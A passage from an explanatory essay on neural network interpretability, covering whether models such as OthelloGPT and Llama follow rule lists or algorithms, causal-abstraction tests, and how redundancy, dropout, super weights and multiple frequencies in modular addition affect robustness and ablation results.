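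The rules also work less well for the step that changes the colour of captured pieces. A bachelor's project tested rules that each specified a square holding one player's piece, a direction, and the number of pieces to flip. Many of these rules had neurons that fired when the rule applied, and in one example a single neuron accounted for a flip. But when the student switched off every neuron in a layer except those whose rules applied to the current move, the layer generally flipped pieces no more accurately than with all its neurons off. The exceptions were later layers, where many neurons stayed on.

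The test covered only one family of rules, and the student couldn't exclude a programming error. Still, the test shows why finding neurons that fire at the right times isn't enough. The project also found that the model's attention layers, which carry information from earlier moves, roughly average a piece's past colours, with more weight on recent moves. This mechanism is simple but awkward to write as a list of ANDs.

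A different objection accepts that the network uses rules but questions whether this is a sign of crude learning. A person follows a game by updating the board after each move. OthelloGPT can't do this because a transformer has no loop. Its finished board for move 20 appears only in the later layers, and the early layers processing move 21 can't access it. Making partly correct guesses in the early layers and improving them in later ones may be the best method available to it.

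The same limit affects the legality rule. Instead of listing every pattern, we could define, for each square and direction, whether a capturable line starts next to the square, and build long lines from shorter ones. This would take 932 rules by my count, instead of 1,036.

The individual rules would be shorter, but they would form chains of up to six definitions, each computed in a later layer than the one before. OthelloGPT uses about five of its eight layers to compute the board state, so it has little room for such chains. The long list mostly repeats the short rule for each place on the board, so its length is weak evidence that training failed to find something simpler.

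OthelloGPT's top prediction is still illegal about once in 10,000 moves, whereas the full list of 1,036 patterns, applied to a correct board, would never be wrong.

### Rules from sparse features

If single neurons take part in several rules at once, as in superposition, a tree for each neuron will fit poorly even when the rules are simple. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, Zhang (2026) tried to separate the rules first. Zhang trained a six-layer transformer on Othello with a smaller board of 36 squares, then trained a replacement for the neurons in each layer. Each replacement had up to 8,192 units called features, only a few of which are active at any move. The replacements hardly changed the model's accuracy.

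Zhang fitted decision trees to the features, using about 700 yes-or-no descriptions of the game and up to ten questions per path.

| Layer | Features with a tree | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

Nearly exact rules almost disappear in deeper layers. Many of those in layer 0 are very simple, such as "nobody has played on square 19 yet". Trees that meet the looser standard do not become steadily rarer, but Zhang notes that most of those in layer 5 are too deep and complex for a person to understand. Combining a hundred trees helped with relatively few features. For 13 per cent of features, neither method reached an F1 of 0.90, which suggests that the 700 descriptions lacked the right concepts. The earlier confusion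 over black and white pieces shows how much the choice of concepts can matter.

Counting redundant rules may overstate how redundant the network is, because some of them may come from the replacement used to read it. In the thesis, one layer 2 feature that detects an almost full board has 29 duplicates, which account for nearly all the repeated rules in that layer. Zhang suspects that training the replacement caused these duplicates.

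Changing features changed the model's predictions in the expected direction. When Zhang swapped the activations of the features for "the last move was 32" and "the last move was 18" in one position, the probability of a move that is legal only after 18 rose from 0.05 to 14.1 per cent. Removing an opponent's piece from the board worked less completely. Switching off nine features for the piece raised the probability of a move that would be legal without it from 0.02 to 7.4 per cent, but lowered the probability of the moves that are legal only with it just from 25.7 to 21.8 per cent. All six experiments used a single game, so they show that some features have the expected effect, but not how many do.

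### Arithmetic in language models

Language models are a different test because their training data cover far more than one set of rules. Addition also has a short general method, which children learn and can apply to numbers of any length. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four open language models complete prompts like "226 − 68 =". The models answered without writing out any working, and they processed each number as a single symbol rather than separate digits.

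In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to answer arithmetic problems correctly. Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern. For example, one fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits, or two equal numbers. The researchers sorted 91 per cent of the most important neurons into types like these.

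A few such rules can pick out one answer. Between 150 and 180, only 158, 168 and 178 are even and leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Adding a second range, from 140 to 165, leaves only 158. In the models, each neuron adds a little to the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. This resembles the voting in a feature channel, except that the neurons check different conditions.

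Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums where that rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy on other sums fell less. This is evidence that the rules help produce the network's answers, and the partial loss is consistent with other rules still contributing to the right answer.

The rules describe the neurons only loosely. Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as following a rule if the sums that activated it overlapped by more than 60 per cent with the sums the rule covers. On average, the sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons than the sums it got right, but those neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score. A list of the rules that omits how much each one contributes to the score would therefore not predict the model's mistakes.

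Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied similar models and found what seems to be a proper algorithm. In their account, a model represents a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. It adds two numbers much as we add hours on a clock, by starting at the first number's position on each circle and rotating by the amount of the second. They showed that the models use these representations, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers. They acknowledge that the same model may also use other methods.

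The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons in different terms. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 8 follows a rule about remainders, but its activation also repeats every ten steps, like a position on a dial. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) offers another way to combine the accounts. In Llama 3 8B, it finds separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and the neurons' heuristics tend to match their group. For example, a neuron for even results belongs to the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 belongs to the hundreds group. The heuristics could then be parts of a digit-by-digit method. This evidence comes from a small, preliminary sample of neurons.

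*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) makes the choice between heuristics and algorithms look less sharp. It reports that three Llama models use many of the same neurons for a sum whether it appears in symbols, computer code or a word problem. When a model got a sum right in one format and wrong in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the first format to the second corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction. These neurons lie in late layers and already favour particular answers, so the copying partly transfers the answer itself. Even so, the result suggests that a model can fail in one context without having a separate mechanism for it, which was the alternative explanation for GPT-3's errors with chickens, ducks and geese.

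The neurons' roles varied more across the three formats than the set of neurons involved. In the largest model, only 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, although the types overlapped much more than expected by chance.

What a network learns also depends on what its training requires. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned multiplication and, given a suitable format, built an explicit representation of the carry. According to the paper, large language models differ because their training data never required them to carry systematically. But *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that models can represent numbers in similar ways and still differ fundamentally in how they organise those representations for use, so a familiar representation doesn't guarantee a familiar method.

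### Heuristics, interactions and irreducible computation

Some researchers hold that neural networks in general are collections of heuristics, and that more capable networks have more heuristics and combine them better. But a long enough list of rules can fit any yes-or-no function with finitely many inputs, so the claim is testable only if the rules are readable and reasonably few, and if they let us predict what happens when we change the network.

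OthelloGPT's legality patterns meet that standard fairly well, but its flipping rules don't. In arithmetic, the rules predict the effect of ablation but not the model's errors. The evidence is also biased toward simple rules, because they are the easiest mechanisms to find. And rules need not exclude a general method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model, and that the paper's methods don't identify a single algorithm.

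Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes a more mathematical claim, that a trained network encodes a small number of AND and OR interactions between its inputs. To find the AND interactions, we measure the output v(T) when only the inputs in a set T keep their values and a neutral baseline replaces the rest. The interaction of a set S is then

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

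The interactions of all subsets of T add up to exactly v(T). If only a few interactions are large, they give a short and accurate description of the network's output.

For "x1 and x2, or not x3", with all inputs on and 0 as the baseline, only three interactions are not zero. They give the output as

1 − x3 + x1·x2·x3.

This is correct on all eight inputs, but it contains no interaction for "x1 and x2" alone. The list also depends on the baseline. If we start with all inputs off and use 1 as the baseline, the same concept has seven interactions instead of three. The parity of eight inputs has an interaction for each of the 255 non-empty sets of inputs. The group has proved that interactions are sparse under certain conditions, but parity doesn't meet them. One of these conditions is that a network becomes more confident on average as more of its inputs are visible.

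A more basic limit is that the interactions depend only on the network's outputs, as do the rules from a pedagogical method. They can describe a function compactly, and different networks that learned the same task should share that description, but we can't use them to predict which neurons we could remove from OthelloGPT.

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, is much more doubtful that there is a mechanism to read. In a 2024 essay, he trained grids of very simple rules by making random changes and keeping those that didn't make the result worse. The grids learned their tasks, but he could see no understandable method in how they worked. He argues that training picks up whatever computations happen to work, like a builder who fits irregular stones into a wall instead of using standard bricks. He calls many of these computations irreducible, meaning there is no shorter way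 to find out what they do than to run them.

The trained skull network from the section on training fits this picture, and so do the neurons in layer 5 of OthelloGPT that no tree describes well. The board representation doesn't fit it, nor do the digit groups in Llama or the compact method that small networks find for modular addition. A weaker version, in which some parts are readable and others aren't, fits all of this evidence. It is hard to refute, though, because a part may look unreadable only until someone finds the right vocabulary. OthelloGPT's board representation, for example, looked far more complicated when researchers searched for black and white pieces.

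### Fitting a rule and using it

All of these views face the problem that a system's behaviour can fit a rule exactly without the system using that rule. The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that two different sets of grammatical rules can allow exactly the same sentences, so a speaker's behaviour fits both even if only one guides it.

Saul Kripke, interpreting Ludwig Wittgenstein, raised a more radical doubt. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but also "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and 5 in every other case. Nothing in their past answers determines whether 68 plus 57 should be 125 or 5. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies this doubt to language models, whose training and tests are always finite. In its experiments, models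 added almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers.

Testing those models only at familiar lengths would have suggested that they had learned a general rule for addition. The collapse is good evidence against a complete rule, but it doesn't show which part is missing. A network might add digits correctly and still fail to line them up in positions that didn't appear in training.

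For a concept with a few on-or-off inputs, we can check every case, so there is no untested case on which "plus" and "quus" could differ. But Quine's question remains, because many rule sets give the same outputs for every input. To choose between them, we have to look inside the network, usually with an interchange intervention. We run the network on two inputs, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as the proposed rule predicts.

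The overlapping network from the first section shows how this works. One of its neurons, A, is on when at least two of "x1", "x2" and "not x3" are true, and the other is on when x3 is off. Suppose we think that A computes "x1 and x2". We run the network with only x1 on, which turns A on, and copy A's value into a run with only x3 on. If A computed "x1 and x2", it would have been off in the first run, and copying its value would leave the answer at no. Instead, the answer changes to yes. The formula fits all eight of the network's answers, but this one intervention shows that the network doesn't compute it in the proposed way.

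### When any algorithm matches any network

In a large network, a variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore map a layer's activations to new coordinates, then swap a group of those coordinates instead of a single neuron. If the network's answers after such swaps match an algorithm's, the algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network. Most studies use linear maps, but the definition doesn't require them.

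Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, the test cannot distinguish between algorithms for the same task. If the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The conditions include that each layer has a different state for every input, that for any given output each layer has some state that would produce it, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

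The overlapping network helps explain the first condition. Both of its neurons are on when only x2 is on, and also when x1 and x2 are both on, so no map could recover "x1 and x2" from them. Real layers have many neurons with continuous values, so different inputs almost always produce different states, even before training. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore contain the algorithm when the network does not. It can identify the input from the state, compute the algorithm's variable, and arrange the new coordinates so that each swap ends in a state with the required output.

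Experiments have found such maps in practice. In one, language models had to complete a sentence about one person giving something to another by naming the recipient. The algorithm's internal variable was the order in which the two names appeared. With a flexible map, this algorithm matched models with random weights almost perfectly. It also matched small trained models that couldn't do the task. The matches held on examples that weren't used to train the map, so ordinary testing on new data didn't expose the problem.

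The maps contained some information about the network. One model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map worked before training and throughout it, but simpler maps worked only later, and linear maps matched almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, so training had evidently made the variable easier to find.

Limiting the map to linear functions avoids the trivial matches, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and some may not. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex the map should be allowed to be. A claim that a network uses a rule should therefore include the map that connects the two, and the claim is stronger when the map is simple. By that standard, the linear probes that found "mine" and "yours" in OthelloGPT are better evidence than the neural-network probes that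 found black and white, because a flexible probe can compute part of the answer itself.

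## What redundancy protects a network against

In OthelloGPT, most legal moves kept more than a tenth of their probability even after researchers switched off every neuron they had found for the relevant pattern. Results like this suggest that redundancy makes networks robust, but that depends on what goes wrong. A network can lose units, noise can disturb their values, or further training can change the weights. An input can also be unlike anything in the training data, or an adversary can design it to cause an error.

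### Voting and shared errors

The classic argument for redundancy comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in the 1950s how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. The idea is to make several copies of a part, give them all the same input, and take a majority vote. If each copy errs independently with probability p, a vote of three is wrong when at least two copies err, which has probability

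3p²(1 − p) + p³.

For n copies, where n is odd, we add up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half of them err:

Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over all j greater than n/2,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of n. As long as p is below one half, adding copies brings the error rate as close to zero as we like.

This only works if the errors are independent. Suppose something, such as a flaw in the input, makes all the copies err together 2 per cent of the time. For each copy's total error rate to stay at 10 per cent, each must err independently in about 8.2 per cent of the remaining cases.

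| Copies | Error rate if all errors are independent | Error rate if 2% of cases fool every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | 2% |

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Adding copies cannot bring the error rate below 2 per cent, and the first few copies provide most of the benefit. The part that counts the votes can also be a common cause, because its errors affect every result.

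### Losing units

In a neural network, the next neuron combines the copies' votes by adding up its weighted inputs. The first section's example network broke when it lost one of its two copies of the neuron for "x1 and x2", because the output fell to exactly ½. With three copies that each supply a third, losing one leaves the output at ⅔, which still counts as yes. With any number of equal copies, the answer stays the same as long as more than half of them remain.

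Copies can also make a network more fragile. Casper and colleagues describe a construction in which two copies have large weights that nearly cancel. In our example, the copies could have weights of 10.5 and −9.5, which add up to the original 1. Deleting the copy with the positive weight makes the network wrong on both inputs where x1 and x2 are on, whereas deleting the neuron from a network with only one copy would cause one error. However, weight decay discourages such large opposing weights.

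Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set units in trained networks to zero in random order and tracked how quickly accuracy fell (*On the importance of single directions for generalization*). It fell faster in networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, than in networks trained on the true labels. The researchers then trained 200 networks with the same layout on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The five that did best on new images tolerated the loss of units better than the five that did worst.

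In another set of 192 networks with varied training settings, the rank correlation between tolerance and test accuracy was 0.91. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to remove something the network depends on. In that case, both the tolerance and the accuracy come from learning a simpler function. The correlation therefore doesn't show that redundancy made the networks generalise.

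*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by changing how many neurons a network uses while keeping its method the same. The networks had 256 neurons in each of two hidden layers and were trained to add numbers modulo 31, which is like adding hours on a 31-hour clock. Ordinary training with Adam, a common version of gradient descent, left about 84 neurons in the first layer nearly unused. The layer had the equivalent of 154 equally strong neurons, according to a measure based on the sizes of the outgoing weights.

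The researchers then rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in this layer got an equally strong learning signal, without changing the signal's direction. The equivalent number of neurons rose to 254, and the network still used the same trigonometric method. These spread-out networks tolerated random deletions better. Their average test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent, although spreading out a network that had already learned the task did not lower its accuracy.

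When the researchers chose which neurons to remove, they could prune the ordinary networks further than the spread-out ones. A spread-out network has few useless neurons to remove, but each neuron matters less. Tolerance of random damage and ease of pruning are therefore different properties, though people often treat both as signs of redundancy.

### Training with missing units

Ordinary training never removes a neuron, so it does not directly train a network to cope with losing one. Dropout does, by switching off random neurons at each training step. It usually also scales up the outputs of the remaining neurons to keep the average output the same.

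Suppose a feature should contribute 1 to the output, and k copies each supply 1/k. If dropout switches off half of the neurons at random, the feature's contribution still averages 1, but it now has a variance of 1/k across training steps. With a squared-error loss, this variance is added to the average loss, so a single neuron adds 1 and four copies add ¼. Dropout therefore favors more copies, whereas weight decay favored no particular number.

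Morcos and colleagues tested how far this protection extends. They trained small networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, then removed units permanently. Training accuracy barely fell until the share of missing units passed the dropout rate. Beyond that, networks trained on random labels lost accuracy quickly. This fits the researchers' prediction that a memorising network would make only as many copies as it needed to withstand dropout during training.

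Networks trained on the true labels held up much better beyond the dropout rate, and about equally well at all three rates. So most of their tolerance must have come from something other than copies made to withstand dropout.

### Noise and accidents of training

Averaging also reduces noise. If n copies have independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, the noise in their average is only σ/√n. If a share ρ of the noise variance is common to all copies, the variance of the average is

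ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

With ρ at 0.2, the noise never falls below about 45 per cent of its original size, however many copies there are.

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues found this kind of averaging in image classifiers. The noise they studied consists of random differences in what the neurons learned, not disturbances while the network runs.

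The researchers kept random subsets of the neurons in the last hidden layer and switched off the rest, without retraining. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, this layer had 512 neurons, but random subsets of about 100 were enough to classify nearly all the training images correctly. Weighted sums of a subset's activations also reproduced the activations of the whole layer almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. The researchers call these subsets clones, and a layer of 512 neurons can be split into about five of them.

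Once a network was larger than one clone, adding neurons reduced its test error towards a limit, and the gap to that limit was proportional to one over the square root of the number of neurons. Quadrupling the number of neurons therefore halves the part of the error that averaging can remove. The limit is the error of 20 separately trained networks voting together. It is above zero because the networks share some mistakes, as the copies in the right-hand column of the voting table do.

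Clones formed only when training included weight decay and continued until the network made no errors on the training images. None appeared in networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, even with 8,192 neurons in the last hidden layer. The widest of these networks misclassified about 8 per cent of its training images. Language models don't predict their training text perfectly either, so these results give little reason to expect clones in them. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) presents averaging over clones only as a possible explanation for why wide networks generalise well.

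### Changes to the weights

Having many exact copies of a mechanism doesn't make it more stable during further training, because the copies all receive the same inputs and the same errors, so training changes them in the same way.

We can check this with the k balanced copies from the section on training, whose weights are all divided by √k. The gradient for a copy's input weights is proportional to its output weight, and the gradient for its output weight is proportional to its activation. Both gradients are smaller by a factor of √k, just as the weights are, so plain gradient descent changes each weight by the same percentage as it would in a single neuron. The copies together therefore behave exactly as that neuron would, and an update that damages the neuron does the same damage to all of the copies.

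With Adam, copies can make the function less stable. Adam's steps are roughly the same size whether the gradients are large or small. Each copy has smaller weights, which the same step changes by a larger percentage, so k copies change the function about √k times as fast as one copy would.

Unused neurons help differently, by giving the network room to learn something new. Sager and colleagues continued training their addition networks on subtraction, which combines the same features differently. The ordinary networks learned it about twice as fast as those that spread the computation over more neurons, largely by using neurons that had been nearly unused.

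### Unusual inputs

Copies give no extra protection against unusual inputs, since they all respond in the same way. Overlapping mechanisms can give some protection if they rely on different inputs. Suppose x1, x4 and x5 always have the same value in the training data, and a network has one mechanism for each. If an unusual input has the wrong value for x4, the mechanisms for x1 and x5 can together outweigh the one for x4. With only two mechanisms, a disagreement would give no indication of which was right. Overlap also fails if the unusual input affects most of the mechanisms at once, as in the six-neuron network for three clauses, where three neurons misfired together.

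A neuron can also seem redundant because the test uses mostly common inputs. In the first section, the neuron for "x1 and x2" looked redundant when a test left out the one input that required it. If that input is rare, even a test that includes it can show almost no loss of accuracy when the neuron is removed.

Something similar happens in real networks. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, studied pruning and quantisation, which stores weights less precisely. Overall accuracy barely changed, but errors were disproportionately high on a small subset of examples. Pruning harmed performance most on features that were rare in the data, and compression amplified existing bias on the affected examples.

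Many units that seem redundant may be there to handle rare inputs. Casper and colleagues measured how many randomly chosen units they could remove while at least 80 per cent of a network's answers stayed the same. This measure is reasonable for comparing networks of different widths, but removing units could cause many errors on rare inputs and still meet the 80 per cent threshold.

### Adversarial inputs

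An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make the network give a wrong answer, often by a change too small for people to notice. Exact copies of a rule can't protect against such inputs because they leave the network's function unchanged. Every input that fooled the original network also fools the duplicated one.

Averaging neurons that only partly agree can make a network less sensitive to small input changes, up to a point. Suppose several neurons detect the same feature, and each neuron's input weights are the sum of a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 3, all at right angles to one another. Each neuron's weights then have length √(1 + 9), or about 3.2. The largest effect a small input change can have on the neuron's weighted sum is proportional to this length. If we average nine such neurons, the individual parts shrink to a combined length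 of 1, so the length of the averaged weights is √(1 + 1), or about 1.4, and the largest effect falls in proportion.

With more neurons it gets closer to 1 but never falls below 1, because the attacker can aim at the shared part. Neurons that learned from the same data probably share much of what makes them easy to fool, so the gain in practice could be much smaller. Doimo and colleagues suggest that clones are a reasonable sign of a network's quality and robustness, but their experiments measured errors on ordinary test images, not on images chosen by an attacker.

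### Why modular addition uses several frequencies

Modular addition is a good example of parts that look redundant but have a job. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds two numbers a and b modulo 113. As in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of language models, the network adds by rotating around circles. It then gives each possible answer c a score close to

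Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over a few values of k.

Each value of k is called a frequency, which is the number of full waves the cosine makes as c runs through all 113 possible answers. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. Because 113 is prime, none equals 1 at any wrong answer, so with exact arithmetic a single frequency is enough to get every sum right.

With a single frequency, the right answer wins only narrowly. When k = 1, it scores 1 and the answers next to it score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, a gap of only 0.0015. Other frequencies have the same gap, although the highest-scoring wrong answers are different numbers. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 16 places away from the right one. Their five cosines are 0.99, 0.96, 0.34, 0.94 and −0.65, which add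 up to 2.59. The right answer scores 5, so the gap is 2.41.

The next table compares this with other choices. The last column shows how much more noise the right answer's lead over the closest wrong answer can withstand than with a single frequency. This assumes that every frequency, or every copy of one, adds independent noise of the same size to each score.

| Frequencies used | Score of right answer | Best score of a wrong answer | Gap as a share of right answer's score | Noise tolerated |
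|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 | 1 |
| Five copies of the same one | 5 | 4.992 | 0.0015 | 2.2 times |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 5 | 2.59 | 0.48 | About 700 times |
| All 56 | 56 | −0.5 | 1.01 | About 4,900 times |

Five different frequencies protect a network much more than five copies of one, because a wrong answer that scores almost as high as the right one at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. Copies of one frequency add little protection because they all give high scores to the same wrong answers.

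This matters in practice because the trained network isn't exact. A sum of five cosines with fitted weights accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with this sum, the test loss fell, so the remaining 5 per cent was mostly noise. Removing all five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

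An ablation test that only counts changed answers could miss what a frequency does. If we drop frequency 52 from the ideal formula, the winning gap falls from 2.41 to 0.76, but every answer stays correct, so the test would classify this frequency as slack.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, prove that under certain conditions the best solution uses every frequency. The margin is the smallest gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong score over all inputs. Making all the weights larger would increase it without changing any answer, so the theorem compares networks with the same total weight norm. It covers networks with one hidden layer, no biases, and neurons that square their weighted sum instead of applying a ReLU. For a prime modulus p and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, the largest possible margin is

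√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)).

In any network that reaches it, each active neuron uses a single frequency, and every one of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies has at least one neuron. For a modulus of 113, the theorem requires at least 448 neurons, which together must use all 56 frequencies.

The norm in this theorem adds up the cubes of the neurons' weight lengths. For neurons that square their inputs, splitting one neuron into exact copies leaves this norm unchanged, much as it leaves the ordinary weight decay penalty unchanged for ReLU neurons. Copying a neuron therefore doesn't change the best margin, but leaving out a frequency always lowers it. The theorem applies to the best solution when the weight penalty is vanishingly small, and it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach that solution. In Morwani and colleagues' experiments with the same type of network and penalty, training did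 approach the predicted margin.

Nanda's transformer used five of the 56 possible frequencies. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, help explain why so few can be enough. Assuming equal weights, they prove that the number of random frequencies needed for a good gap grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies give at least an even chance of a gap larger than 10 per cent of the right answer's score when the modulus is 113, and twelve are enough when it is one million. In networks with more than one hidden layer or with learned representations of the inputs, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically. Solutions with one frequency also exist, but training rarely produces them.

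Neurons that share a frequency can have different phases, meaning that their waves peak at different numbers, so they aren't simply copies of each other. A single ReLU neuron's contribution depends on its phase as well as on the sum, but the effects of phase tend to cancel when we average over many phases. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if the neurons have random phases, the probability that the network answers correctly approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

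### Single weights that a model depends on

Redundancy does not protect large networks in general, because some single weights among billions matter a great deal. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight to zero in an early layer of Llama-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, and the model then produced gibberish. The table gives its average accuracy on seven tests and its perplexity on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely next words.

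| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| 7,000 other very large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| The super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| The super weight set to zero, but its main effect restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The model therefore tolerates one kind of damage very well but is extremely sensitive to another. Most models that Yu and colleagues examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six.

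The super weight helps create one exceptionally large activation, which skip connections carry through the rest of the model. Restoring this activation, the "main effect" in the table, recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, so the weight also matters in other ways. Later layers may have several mechanisms for the same task, but these can all depend on the same early activation. If they do, the extra mechanisms can't protect the model against losing the super weight, because they can all fail together.

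*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models by removing weights from the published list. In five other models, removing the largest weights had no measurable effect, and the paper concludes that not every language model has this weakness. But Llama-7B also tolerated the loss of thousands of its largest weights, so the second test may have missed the weights that matter.

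They also found that training only the 4,096 largest weights in the model OLMo-1B reduced its accuracy on four-choice science questions from 61 to 26 per cent, about the same as guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer instead raised accuracy to 64 per cent.

Models that spread their work more evenly may be less vulnerable. A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, and training usually encourages it to use them evenly. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) reports tests for the company Ceramic in which Wesel removed suspected super weights from several such models. All but one could still write coherently. The exception was a Qwen3 model, whose super weights were in three experts that earlier work had found to be essential. Wesel suspects that Qwen3's looser balancing rule lets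 its experts specialise more, but he didn't test this by training models with different rules.

### Whether redundancy arose because it helps

A network can benefit from redundancy that developed for some other reason. To show that training produced the redundancy because of the benefit, we would need evidence that the benefit lowers the loss, or that the redundancy changes when the benefit changes.

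Dropout meets this standard fairly well. Removing units during training raises the loss, redundant copies reduce that damage, and memorising networks came to tolerate the removal of up to about the same share of units as in training. Redundancy in modular addition also has a plausible explanation of this kind. Larger gaps between the scores for right and wrong answers lower the loss for a given size of weights, and using several frequencies widens these gaps. But here the benefit is more confident answers on ordinary inputs, and any tolerance of damage is a side effect.

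When Casper and colleagues doubled the width of image classifiers, redundancy usually more than doubled, as measured by the number of removable units, correlated units or both. Correlated units grew this fast even when the networks were memorising random labels, so they can't be a sign of better generalisation. Adding dropout, weight decay or altered training images only modestly affected these trends. Similarly, some language models partially recover after ablation, but this self-repair doesn't show that training selected for the ability to compensate for a loss.

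The modular addition networks that Sager and colleagues trained give the clearest evidence of redundancy with another cause. Whether a neuron stayed in use depended on how strong its learning signal was compared with the forces shrinking its weights, such as weight decay. This process did not test whether the network could survive losing neurons. In ordinary training, the computation was spread almost evenly over the layer when the network first fitted its training data. By the time the network could add new pairs of numbers, the equivalent of about 40 per cent of the neurons had dropped out of use, even though a more even spread would have made it more tolerant of random damage.

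## What redundancy does to ablation tests and circuit explanations

An ablation test switches off part of a network and checks what changes. Redundancy can make the result misleading even in a tiny network. Suppose two neurons, A and B, each compute "x1 and x2". The output neuron adds A, B and 1 − x3, and outputs yes if the total is above ½, so the network computes the concept from the first section, "x1 and x2, or not x3". When all three inputs are on, the total is 2. Switching off either A or B lowers it to 1, so the output is still yes. Switching off both lowers it to 0, and the output becomes no.

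Someone who switches off the two neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the network needs at least one of them. The duplicated network in the first section didn't have this problem, because each copy supplied only half of what the answer required. Recording the total instead of the answer would help here, since the total falls from 2 to 1 when one neuron is off, but it wouldn't help if a later neuron capped the total at 1.

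### Overdetermination

Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. In the simplest counterfactual theory of causation, a rock breaks a window only if the window would have stayed whole without that rock. If two rocks hit the window at the same moment, and either would have been enough, the theory implies that neither broke it.

Preemption is a related problem. For example, one rock breaks a window, and a second rock flies through the empty frame a moment later. Without the first rock, the second would have broken the window, but most people would say that only the first rock broke it.

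McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ask a similar question about language models. If researchers remove a layer and a later one makes up for it, which is responsible for the answer, the layer that originally produced it or the one that took over? They suggest using Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causation. One version lets us hold other facts fixed as they actually were when we test a possible cause. If we hold fixed that the late rock never touched the glass, the window stays whole without the early rock, so the early rock is the cause. When both rocks hit together, neither passes this test alone, but the pair does, so each rock counts as part of the cause.

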